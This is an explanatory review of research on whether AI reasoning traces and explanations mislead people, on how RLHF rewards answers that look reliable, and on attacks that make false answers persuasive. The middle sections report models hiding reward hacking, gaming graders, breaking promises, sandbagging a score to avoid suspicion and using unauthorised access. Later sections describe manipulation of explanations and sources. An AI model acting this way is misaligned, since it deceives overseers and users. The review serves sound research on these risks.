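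A model's reasoning trace shows the words it writes but not the calculations that produce them. Suppose a user says they think the answer to a physics problem is B. The hint might sway the model towards B, and the model might then write several lines of algebra that arrive at B without mentioning the hint. A reader would see the algebra and have no reason to suspect that anything else had influenced the answer. Citations can mislead in the same way when a model answers from memory and then finds a page that supports the answer.

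Developers commonly train these models by rewarding right final answers, which encourages the models to write reasoning traces that lead to right answers, whether or not the traces describe their calculations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without making sense to a reader. It also cites evidence that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

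Users of commercial chatbots often don't see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead, according to Palod and colleagues. A summary can add new mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a model must calculate an integral, the area under a curve between two limits. The trace correctly describes the limits as symmetric, but the summary, written by GPT-4o-mini, wrongly describes the curve itself as symmetric. The final answer is still right.

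A post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer has been chosen, is even further removed from the process that produced the answer. If another model wrote the explanation, it may be clear and correct, but it can't show how the first model found the answer.

People have trouble telling genuine explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw one explanation at a time gave answers the same trust ratings whether the explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

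An unfaithful reasoning trace can still help people judge an answer. Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author came up with it, and a reader who can follow the steps can check them without knowing what happened inside the model. Unfaithfulness is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know why the model behaved as it did, for instance to find out whether a user's hint influenced it.

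### Do traces and explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces on high school graduates recruited through Prolific, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they would struggle to check an answer for themselves.

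Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided whether each was correct. They earned $3 for taking part and another 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace.
- The fourth saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it.
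- The fifth saw V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

In the fourth group, the researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. V3 therefore had to defend wrong answers, much as it would for someone trying to deceive people.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
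| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The figures in Palod and colleagues' paper don't support their abstract, which concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations increased acceptance whether or not the answer was right, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the explanation in favour of the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. The full trace left it almost unchanged, and the summary lowered it slightly. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in all four groups with extra text than in the group without it, and they did as well with the full trace as with arguments on both sides.

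These differences are also uncertain. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. If the judgements are independent, the standard error of a difference in discrimination between two groups is about 10 points, so even the gains of nearly 15 points could be due to chance. The true uncertainty may be greater, because each person made eight judgements, which may not be independent. The evidence is somewhat better that the trace and the explanation in favour made people accept more right answers. Each increased acceptance by about 14 points, with a standard error of about 7.

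Part of the disagreement between the abstract and the figures comes from how Palod and colleagues measure "false trust". They define it as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *R* and *W* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, and half of the answers are wrong, false trust is

*W* / (*R* + *W*).

This measure of false trust can fall even if people accept just as many wrong answers, because accepting more right ones increases the denominator. It was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the full trace (54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0)) and a low of 40.9% for arguments on both sides. So this measure doesn't show that traces or explanations increased false trust either. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge. But participants in the other groups also had limited knowledge,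 and they did better with a trace or explanation to read.

The explanation in favour had much the same effect as Theta's explanations without links in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Both persuaded people more when the answer was right, perhaps because it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim. People also accepted slightly more wrong answers when given these explanations, though both increases are too small to be sure of.

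The effects also depended on what people said they knew. Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, but 64% when they saw the full trace. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was highest with the full trace (59%), followed by the summary and arguments on both sides (both 57%), the explanation in favour (51%) and the answer alone (47%). Some of these groups are small, so the order could easily change in a larger experiment. But the results don't support the idea that traces do the most harm to people who know the least.

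### When a trace seems helpful

Asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, participants said yes 83% of the time for the explanation in favour and only 56.5% of the time for the full trace. Yet the trace was the only text R1 wrote while working towards its answer, and V3 wrote the explanation afterwards. A feeling of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation describes what the model did.

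It was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The published percentages can be used to calculate how people judged answers whose traces they did or did not find helpful.

| How participants rated the text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 4 |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 30 |
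| Arguments for and against, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 27 |
| Arguments for and against, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 2 |

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. When they didn't, they rejected most of the wrong answers. One explanation is that a confused or clumsy trace works as a warning, while a smooth one leads people to accept whatever answer follows. Alternatively, people who already believed an answer may have been more willing to call its trace helpful. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

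Two-sided explanations showed the opposite pattern. People who found them helpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who did not. This is the paper's best evidence that two-sided explanations work differently from traces, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Two-sided explanations might help because a model can find a real flaw in a wrong answer but not in a right one. In the paper's example, V3 argues against a correct answer by listing mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 made any of them. A reader who notices that the objections are only hypothetical has some reason to accept the answer. The effect would also depend on whether V3 found real flaws in the wrong answers, which this example doesn't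 show. If its objections were equally vague for right and wrong answers, readers would accept both less often, as they would with a badly placed hedge.

Showing people arguments on both sides instead of the full trace lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, but it also lowered their acceptance of right answers by about 7 points. Which format is better depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. In the experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, the two formats performed about equally well. If a system were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, the two-sided version would lead readers to accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 answers, but also to reject about 6.6 more right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.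 That may well be true of medical doses, but not of most everyday questions.

People might also adjust to a more reliable system by accepting more of its answers. The figures from an experiment with so many errors would then not apply to that system.

### Following a trace and judging an answer

A trace can be hard to use because of its length. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per maths question. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had about two and a half minutes per problem, including the questionnaires, so they could only have skimmed a trace of that length.

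Felder and colleagues built a system called ReTrace to make reasoning traces easier to follow. A language model divides the trace into phases, such as restating the problem, breaking it down, trying solutions and evaluating them, and writes a short summary of each. The user sees an overview and can open any part to read the original text. One version shows the phases as nested boxes, and the other as a timeline. One of the four experts who tried early designs complained that in the raw trace "there was everything and you had to scroll".

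In the main study, 18 people with varied backgrounds used both versions and the raw text. With ReTrace, they summarised the model's strategy better and found the task less demanding.

This does not necessarily contradict Palod and colleagues' warning about traces, because Felder and colleagues tested whether people understood what a trace contained, while Palod and colleagues tested whether people could tell if the answer was right. Someone can summarise an argument accurately without noticing that it is wrong. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that a trace matches the model's internal calculations, so their participants could understand the trace well and still be mistaken about how the model worked.

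Several differences in design could also matter:

- **Access to the original:** ReTrace's summaries linked back to the full text, so users could check a suspicious step. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the summary replaced the trace, and discrimination was somewhat lower with the summary than with the full trace.
- **Task:** ReTrace's users had to explain the model's approach, which gave them a reason to read the steps. Palod and colleagues' participants needed only a yes or no, and could settle for a general impression.
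- **Knowledge:** Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that most participants could not solve. A clear layout helps a reader find the step where an argument fails, but they still need to know enough to recognise the error.
- **Comparison:** Felder and colleagues compared structured traces with raw ones, so their study can't show whether a structured trace is better than no trace at all.

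Better presentation could therefore reduce overreliance or increase it. If users open the steps and check them, a clearer layout should help them find mistakes. But if the layout mainly makes the reasoning feel easy to follow, they may react like the participants who found R1's traces helpful and accepted 84% of the wrong answers. To test this, an experiment would need to show people right and wrong answers with raw and structured versions of the same traces, and record which answers they accept.

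## How can training teach a model to look reliable without being so?

Developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. If the judges can't check the content, training favours answers that look right, whether or not they are right. Votes on a public ranking site show a preference for such answers. How much this training makes models mislead people is less certain, because the best-known experiment had flaws that probably exaggerated the effect. There is better evidence that some models, late in training, do what they have learned their grader rewards even when their developers want something else.

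### From people's choices to a trained model

The usual name for training on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any answer.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher.

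Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to judge all the answers that the third step requires. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the correct answers that developers want and what they measure, which is whether answers seem correct to raters with little time. The reward model reproduces the raters' judgments, including their mistakes, so a chatbot can raise its score either by being right or by exploiting those mistakes.

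Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the odds that a rater prefers the first are

e^(*a* − *b*).

As an example with invented figures, suppose raters never open links. They choose a right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) when both have equally good citations, and they choose an answer with citations over one without 80% of the time (4 to 1) when both are equally correct. If the two preferences add up in the score, raters will choose a wrong answer with citations over a right answer without them at odds of 4 to 1.5, or 73% of the time.

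The chatbot from the first section is right 80% of the time and cites sources in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose training changes only whether it adds citations, not what it knows. RLHF normally includes a penalty for straying far from the original model. In the textbook version, if training with a given penalty multiplies the odds of citing by 4, training with half that penalty multiplies them by 16.

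| Training | Right answers with citations | Wrong answers with citations | Cue validity (percentage points) | Cited answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 | 92% |
| Odds of citing × 4 | 97% | 63% | 34 | 86% |
| Odds of citing × 16 | 99% | 87% | 12 | 82% |

The chatbot is still right 80% of the time, but the same raters would prefer it to the untrained version in 54% of comparisons after the lighter training and 56% after the heavier training. Its developers could easily mistake this for progress. Only a fifth of the answers are wrong, but they account for more than half of the gain because most of the right answers already had citations.

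If raters opened the links and preferred citations only when they supported the claim, the model would get no reward for adding an irrelevant link to a wrong answer.

### What people vote for

Real voters also seem to give credit for irrelevant citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how features of an answer affected its chance of winning, allowing for each model's overall strength.

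Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.33), as did answers with more citations (0.21). The length coefficient means that an answer one unit longer on the study's standardised scale would win about 58% of otherwise even contests. Length mattered less than half as much when people wanted to look up a fact.

A language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judged whether each one supported the claim. Voters favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

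These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Voters may have liked answers with more citations because those answers may also cover more ground. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or nearly supported the claim, so even a voter who opened them might have been satisfied. Citations were also far from decisive, since the three most successful models were reasoning models, which cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

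Voters also favoured answers that cited technical forums, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. The lower preference for Wikipedia may be reasonable, since its articles are often broad and can be a poor source for the latest news.

The evidence on lists and headings is weaker. In a separate comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, people leaned towards the version without search for tasks such as editing text. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that this version's more frequent lists and headings may have helped, but the preference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). It hardly matters for training whether voters also believe the tidier answer, because the reward model learns from their votes whatever their reasons.

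Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or flattering to the rater's views. They also cite a study by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model against a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model wrote longer answers of lower quality. Ibrahim and colleagues call the combination of citations, structure and assertive phrasing "expert mimicry".

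Reward models can also have their own biases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits such biases and conceals that it does so. They built it this way to test methods of detecting hidden aims, so it shows that a model can learn this behaviour but not that ordinary training produces it.

### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

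Wen and colleagues tried to show the whole process using ordinary training methods and real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general votes on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

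Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged work the models produced before and after training. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The false approval rates below cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
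|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The judges' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became hardly any more accurate. Lack of effort by the judges doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions for both the trained and untrained models, and took slightly longer over the trained model's programs.

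The trained model's evidence was more persuasive. Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Training also removed signs of error. The untrained model might argue for one answer and end by defending the other, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout. In the Theta experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so removing contradictions from wrong answers can do as much harm as adding false signs of quality.

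The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so the judges tended to test them instead of following the logic, and the programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests, though it passed just 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded, not whether the passage supported the answer. During training, the chatbot was given only the start of each passage, and in 86 to 88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore teach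 the chatbot to argue persuasively but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say Wen's team regarded the missing information as a realistic part of the design, since human judges often lack information too, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

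The criticism undermines the claim that standard training has an effect this large. The experiment still shows what can happen when neither the chatbot nor its grader can find out the truth, roughly as in the invented example above. Such situations do occur in practice, for instance when a rater has only a minute to judge an answer about a rare disease, but the experiment can't show how common they are.

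Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements, so their rerun can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, the training might still reduce the total harm by removing enough errors. Suppose the approval rate for wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, while the number of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100. People would then approve about 20 wrong answers instead of 24.

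Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them. They write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### When openly admitting a shortcut stopped being a reliable sign

Training can also make a model's reasoning trace a less informative cue. When a model cheats on a task (known as reward hacking), for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, it often writes in its trace that it is doing so. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a language model that read these traces caught much more of this cheating than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. The paper also found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing them down.

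Google later described a similar case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from the small training run where this happened, which was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

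These figures measure different things. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model wrote much less about hacking but still revealed most of its hacks.

The change still matters to anyone who is reassured by a clean trace. If 10% of solutions were hacks at the start, about 1 in 80 solutions with clean traces would have been a hack then, compared with about 1 in 20 at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

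### False signs of good work in recent models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The study is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

The clearest case of mimicry comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The misleading cue was a believable number of mistakes, which would have made the attempt look honest to someone who saw only the score.

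In other cases, models tailored their work to a grader. Versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to match. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

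A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that the model is taking a grader into account. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity instead of its text and found signs that it was doing so in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

These examples come from training and from tests on demanding tasks, so they can't show how often a chatbot pretends to have checked an everyday answer. The problem may also be shrinking: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the tests would also catch a model that hides its cheating.

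### Error, indifference or strategy?

A chatbot might give a wrong answer about eggs and add, "I checked this against official guidance", when it has checked nothing. There are at least three possible explanations. The first is ordinary error, in which the model produces the sentence because such sentences often follow advice in the human writing it learned from. The second is that training rewarded the sentence whether or not any checking took place. This is the closest machine equivalent of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. The third is strategy, in which the model produces the false sentence because it has some representation of what its grader or reader will check.

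The answer reads the same under each explanation, so the way to tell them apart is to change the model's circumstances and see what happens to its false claims.

| Explanation | If the model gets better information | If the model learns that its grader checks such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Fewer false claims | Little change |
| Indifference | Little change | Little change, until further training penalises them |
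| Strategy | Little change while false claims still pay | Fewer false claims, which return when checking stops |

Real behaviour may be a mixture, and the model's own account is not enough to tell. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe a similar approach to deciding whether a model failed to notice a harm or noticed it and went ahead. They consider what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed when the task was changed slightly. They also read its reasoning, but treat it with caution.

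Sometimes a model's reasoning trace does suggest strategy. In an example OpenAI published, a model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway and whether anyone would know, concluded that they would, and decided to obey. Someone who saw only the result would have called the model obedient, but it seems to have obeyed because it might get caught.

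A simple calculation explains why training might favour such behaviour. Suppose a false claim of having checked earns a gain of *g* in reward, a monitor catches it with probability *p*, and the penalty when caught is *c*. The false claim pays on average if

*g* > *pc*.

If the penalty for a detected false claim is ten times the gain from making one, false claims lower the model's expected reward only when the monitor catches more than 10% of them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses incentives of this kind for safety rules. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, but further training may lower it again as the model gets better at evading the monitor. Baum also argues that training on results can favour motivated reasoning, which works towards a convenient conclusion, even when no one grades the reasoning. The paper explains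 why a model might learn these habits but does not measure how often models do.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues carried out the most direct test of the strategic explanation. A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In one example where the two goals conflicted, a user asked for an odd number, but text attached to the request revealed that a grader would reward even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 model decided to ignore the user.

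The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but telling a model what its grader wants is a poor general test, since the model may recognise the test and react to that. They instead trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, until the copies behaved as if the claims in them were true. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Because the grader and the leadership disagreed in both cases, the researchers ruled out the innocent explanation that the model follows the grader only because it assumes the developers want the same thing.

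Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The researchers did this with early and late versions of o3 from a training run for capability only, with no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
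|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The two copies had the same abilities and the same training until they read different documents, so neither ordinary error nor a fixed habit explains the last row well. When the late version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of cases. A tester who saw only those cases would have thought the model was honest. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, what it had learned about the grader again affected its behavior much more late in training than early on.

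The researchers repeated the test with trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more strongly than the early one. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader much more than the original did, with the average difference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

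These findings are limited as evidence about chatbots in use. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tasks all involved code or computer tools. The invented documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The method also can't show whether a model treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

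*why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a compatible result for another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. Whether the model gamed a task depended on what it had been led to believe about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit would not vary this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

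Strategy is often unnecessary to explain the cues that readers see in everyday answers. If voters reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, training on their votes can produce irrelevant citations even if the model has no representation of a grader. A model without web search can also invent a reference through ordinary error. Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these cases. Researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that graders open every link and another that graders only count them, then compare how often the cited pages support the answers. If the second copy cited worse sources although both could find good ones, that would be evidence of strategy. If both cited equally bad sources, habit or error would be more likely.

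## How do attackers make false answers look reliable?

An attacker can make a false answer look reliable by manipulating the explanation that comes with it, the web pages the AI system reads, or the interface in which the answer appears. In one experiment, people who judged answers by their explanations trusted well-argued wrong answers about as much as right ones. Outside the laboratory, chatbots have recommended fraudulent shops, and criminals have used genuine ChatGPT pages to spread malware. Nobody has good figures for how many people such attacks deceive.

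| What the attacker controls | Example | Real attack or demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | A persuasive argument for a wrong exam answer | Experiments only |
| The sources | A cloned shop that a chatbot cites | Real, though the scammers may not have been aiming at chatbots |
| The interface: shared chats | A page on ChatGPT's own website that leads Mac users to install malware | Real |
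| The interface: summaries | A false security warning in an email summary | Demonstration, though marketers have used a related trick |
| The interface: assistant panels | A copy of a browser's AI sidebar | Demonstration |

### Good arguments for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) imagine an attacker who leaves an AI's wrong answer unchanged and rewrites only the reasons for it, for instance with software that sits between the model and the user. Someone with that much access could often change the answer too, so the experiment is most useful as a test of how much an argument can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

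The researchers showed 205 people multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Each person saw 40 questions, and the AI's answers were right on 10 and wrong on 30. A language model wrote the explanations, with instructions to defend whichever answer it received. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

One sample question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI's answer is that the epiglottis moves up, but it actually folds down. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid and cites a real physiology textbook with its ISBN.

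| Main reason for the rating | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 0.06 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 1.29 |
| Trust or distrust of AI in general | 4.03 | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| All ratings (calculated from the published averages) | 4.43 | 4.81 | 0.38 |

Participants cited the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

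This is partly because people who know the right answer tend to cite their own knowledge, which leaves mostly people who didn't know it in the top row. They could have told right answers from wrong ones only if the explanations revealed the errors, and evidently the explanations rarely did.

Fan and colleagues define a "trust miscalibration gap" as trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations minus trust in right answers with valid ones. The gap is about −0.4 across all ratings and slightly negative even among people who relied on the explanation, although Fan and colleagues write that a positive gap emerges. Wrong answers got most of the trust that right answers got.

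The experiment can't show how much of that trust came from the persuasion, because the explanations of right and wrong answers followed the same templates and no group saw a wrong answer without an explanation. People might have given a wrong answer 4.4 even without one.

The ratings also don't directly measure whether participants would rely on an answer. The sample survey page asks how much they trust the *explanation*, and the researchers did not record which answer participants would have chosen themselves. A person could find the explanation of swallowing sensible and still choose another option. The researchers also discarded the explanations that another language model had rated least convincing. An attacker might filter explanations this way, but a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake does not, so the results are a better guide to deliberate attacks than to everyday errors.

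### Where people couldn't tell

The questions ranged from easy to hard, as judged by the model GPT-4o, and came from six subject areas. The overall averages don't show the large differences between them.

| Questions | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
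| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On easy questions, participants marked wrong answers down by more than a point, even when the argument was good. On hard questions, and in medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This may be because exam writers design wrong options to sound plausible, while the right answer to a hard medical question may sound obscure. The results by subject are less certain than the results by difficulty, because their statistical tests treat every rating as independent, even though each participant gave up to 40.

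If the pattern holds outside exams, misleading explanations will work best on the questions people most need help with. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug is in much the same position as the participants who got the hard questions.

Participants with the strongest trust in AI rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 on average and in right answers at 5.78, a bigger difference than in any other trust group. Fan and colleagues describe people who already trusted AI as among the most vulnerable. This group trusted both kinds of answer more than other groups did, but by this measure they were also the best at telling right from wrong. Among age groups, the difference was smallest for participants aged 18 to 24, who trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones, which could be due to chance. The difference was about half a point or more in every older group.

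Seeing many wrong answers made people only a little more cautious. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 towards the end, although three quarters of the answers were wrong.

### Citations and a neutral tone

The explanations combined seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats. In nearly every subject, explanations with citations or statistics earned more trust than those with only general reasons. A neutral tone usually earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most persuasive when they look like expert communication.

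That broad conclusion is plausible, and it fits the small gain in trust from citations in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral. The paper's ranking of particular combinations is much less reliable. The top-ranked combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual formatting, for which wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. But there were 126 combinations, so if the ratings were spread evenly, each had about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones. With so few ratings for each, a rough calculation suggests that the largest gap among the 126 would be about 1 point by chance alone.

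The rest of the ranking also looks like chance. Explanations with equations appeared only in maths and logic questions, so each combination that included them probably had only a few ratings. These combinations fill half of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten.

The advantage of a neutral tone in Fan and colleagues' experiment seems to conflict with Yazan and colleagues' finding that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot when it was wrong. But Fan and colleagues measured trust in an explanation, while Yazan and colleagues measured agreement with an answer. The sympathetic explanations in Fan and colleagues' experiment may also have been too clumsy to work. For example, the one about swallowing begins, "I understand human biology can feel overwhelming". An attacker would probably do better with a tone that suits the subject.

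### Deceptive fact-checks

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that Fan and colleagues' experiment lacks. The researchers asked 589 people in the US to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

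A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also made people doubt true headlines, and deceptive explanations strengthened that effect too.

The explanations included the kind of detail found in real reports. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the AI added that Planned Parenthood was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. A reader who had never heard of the tour had little reason to think it was made up.

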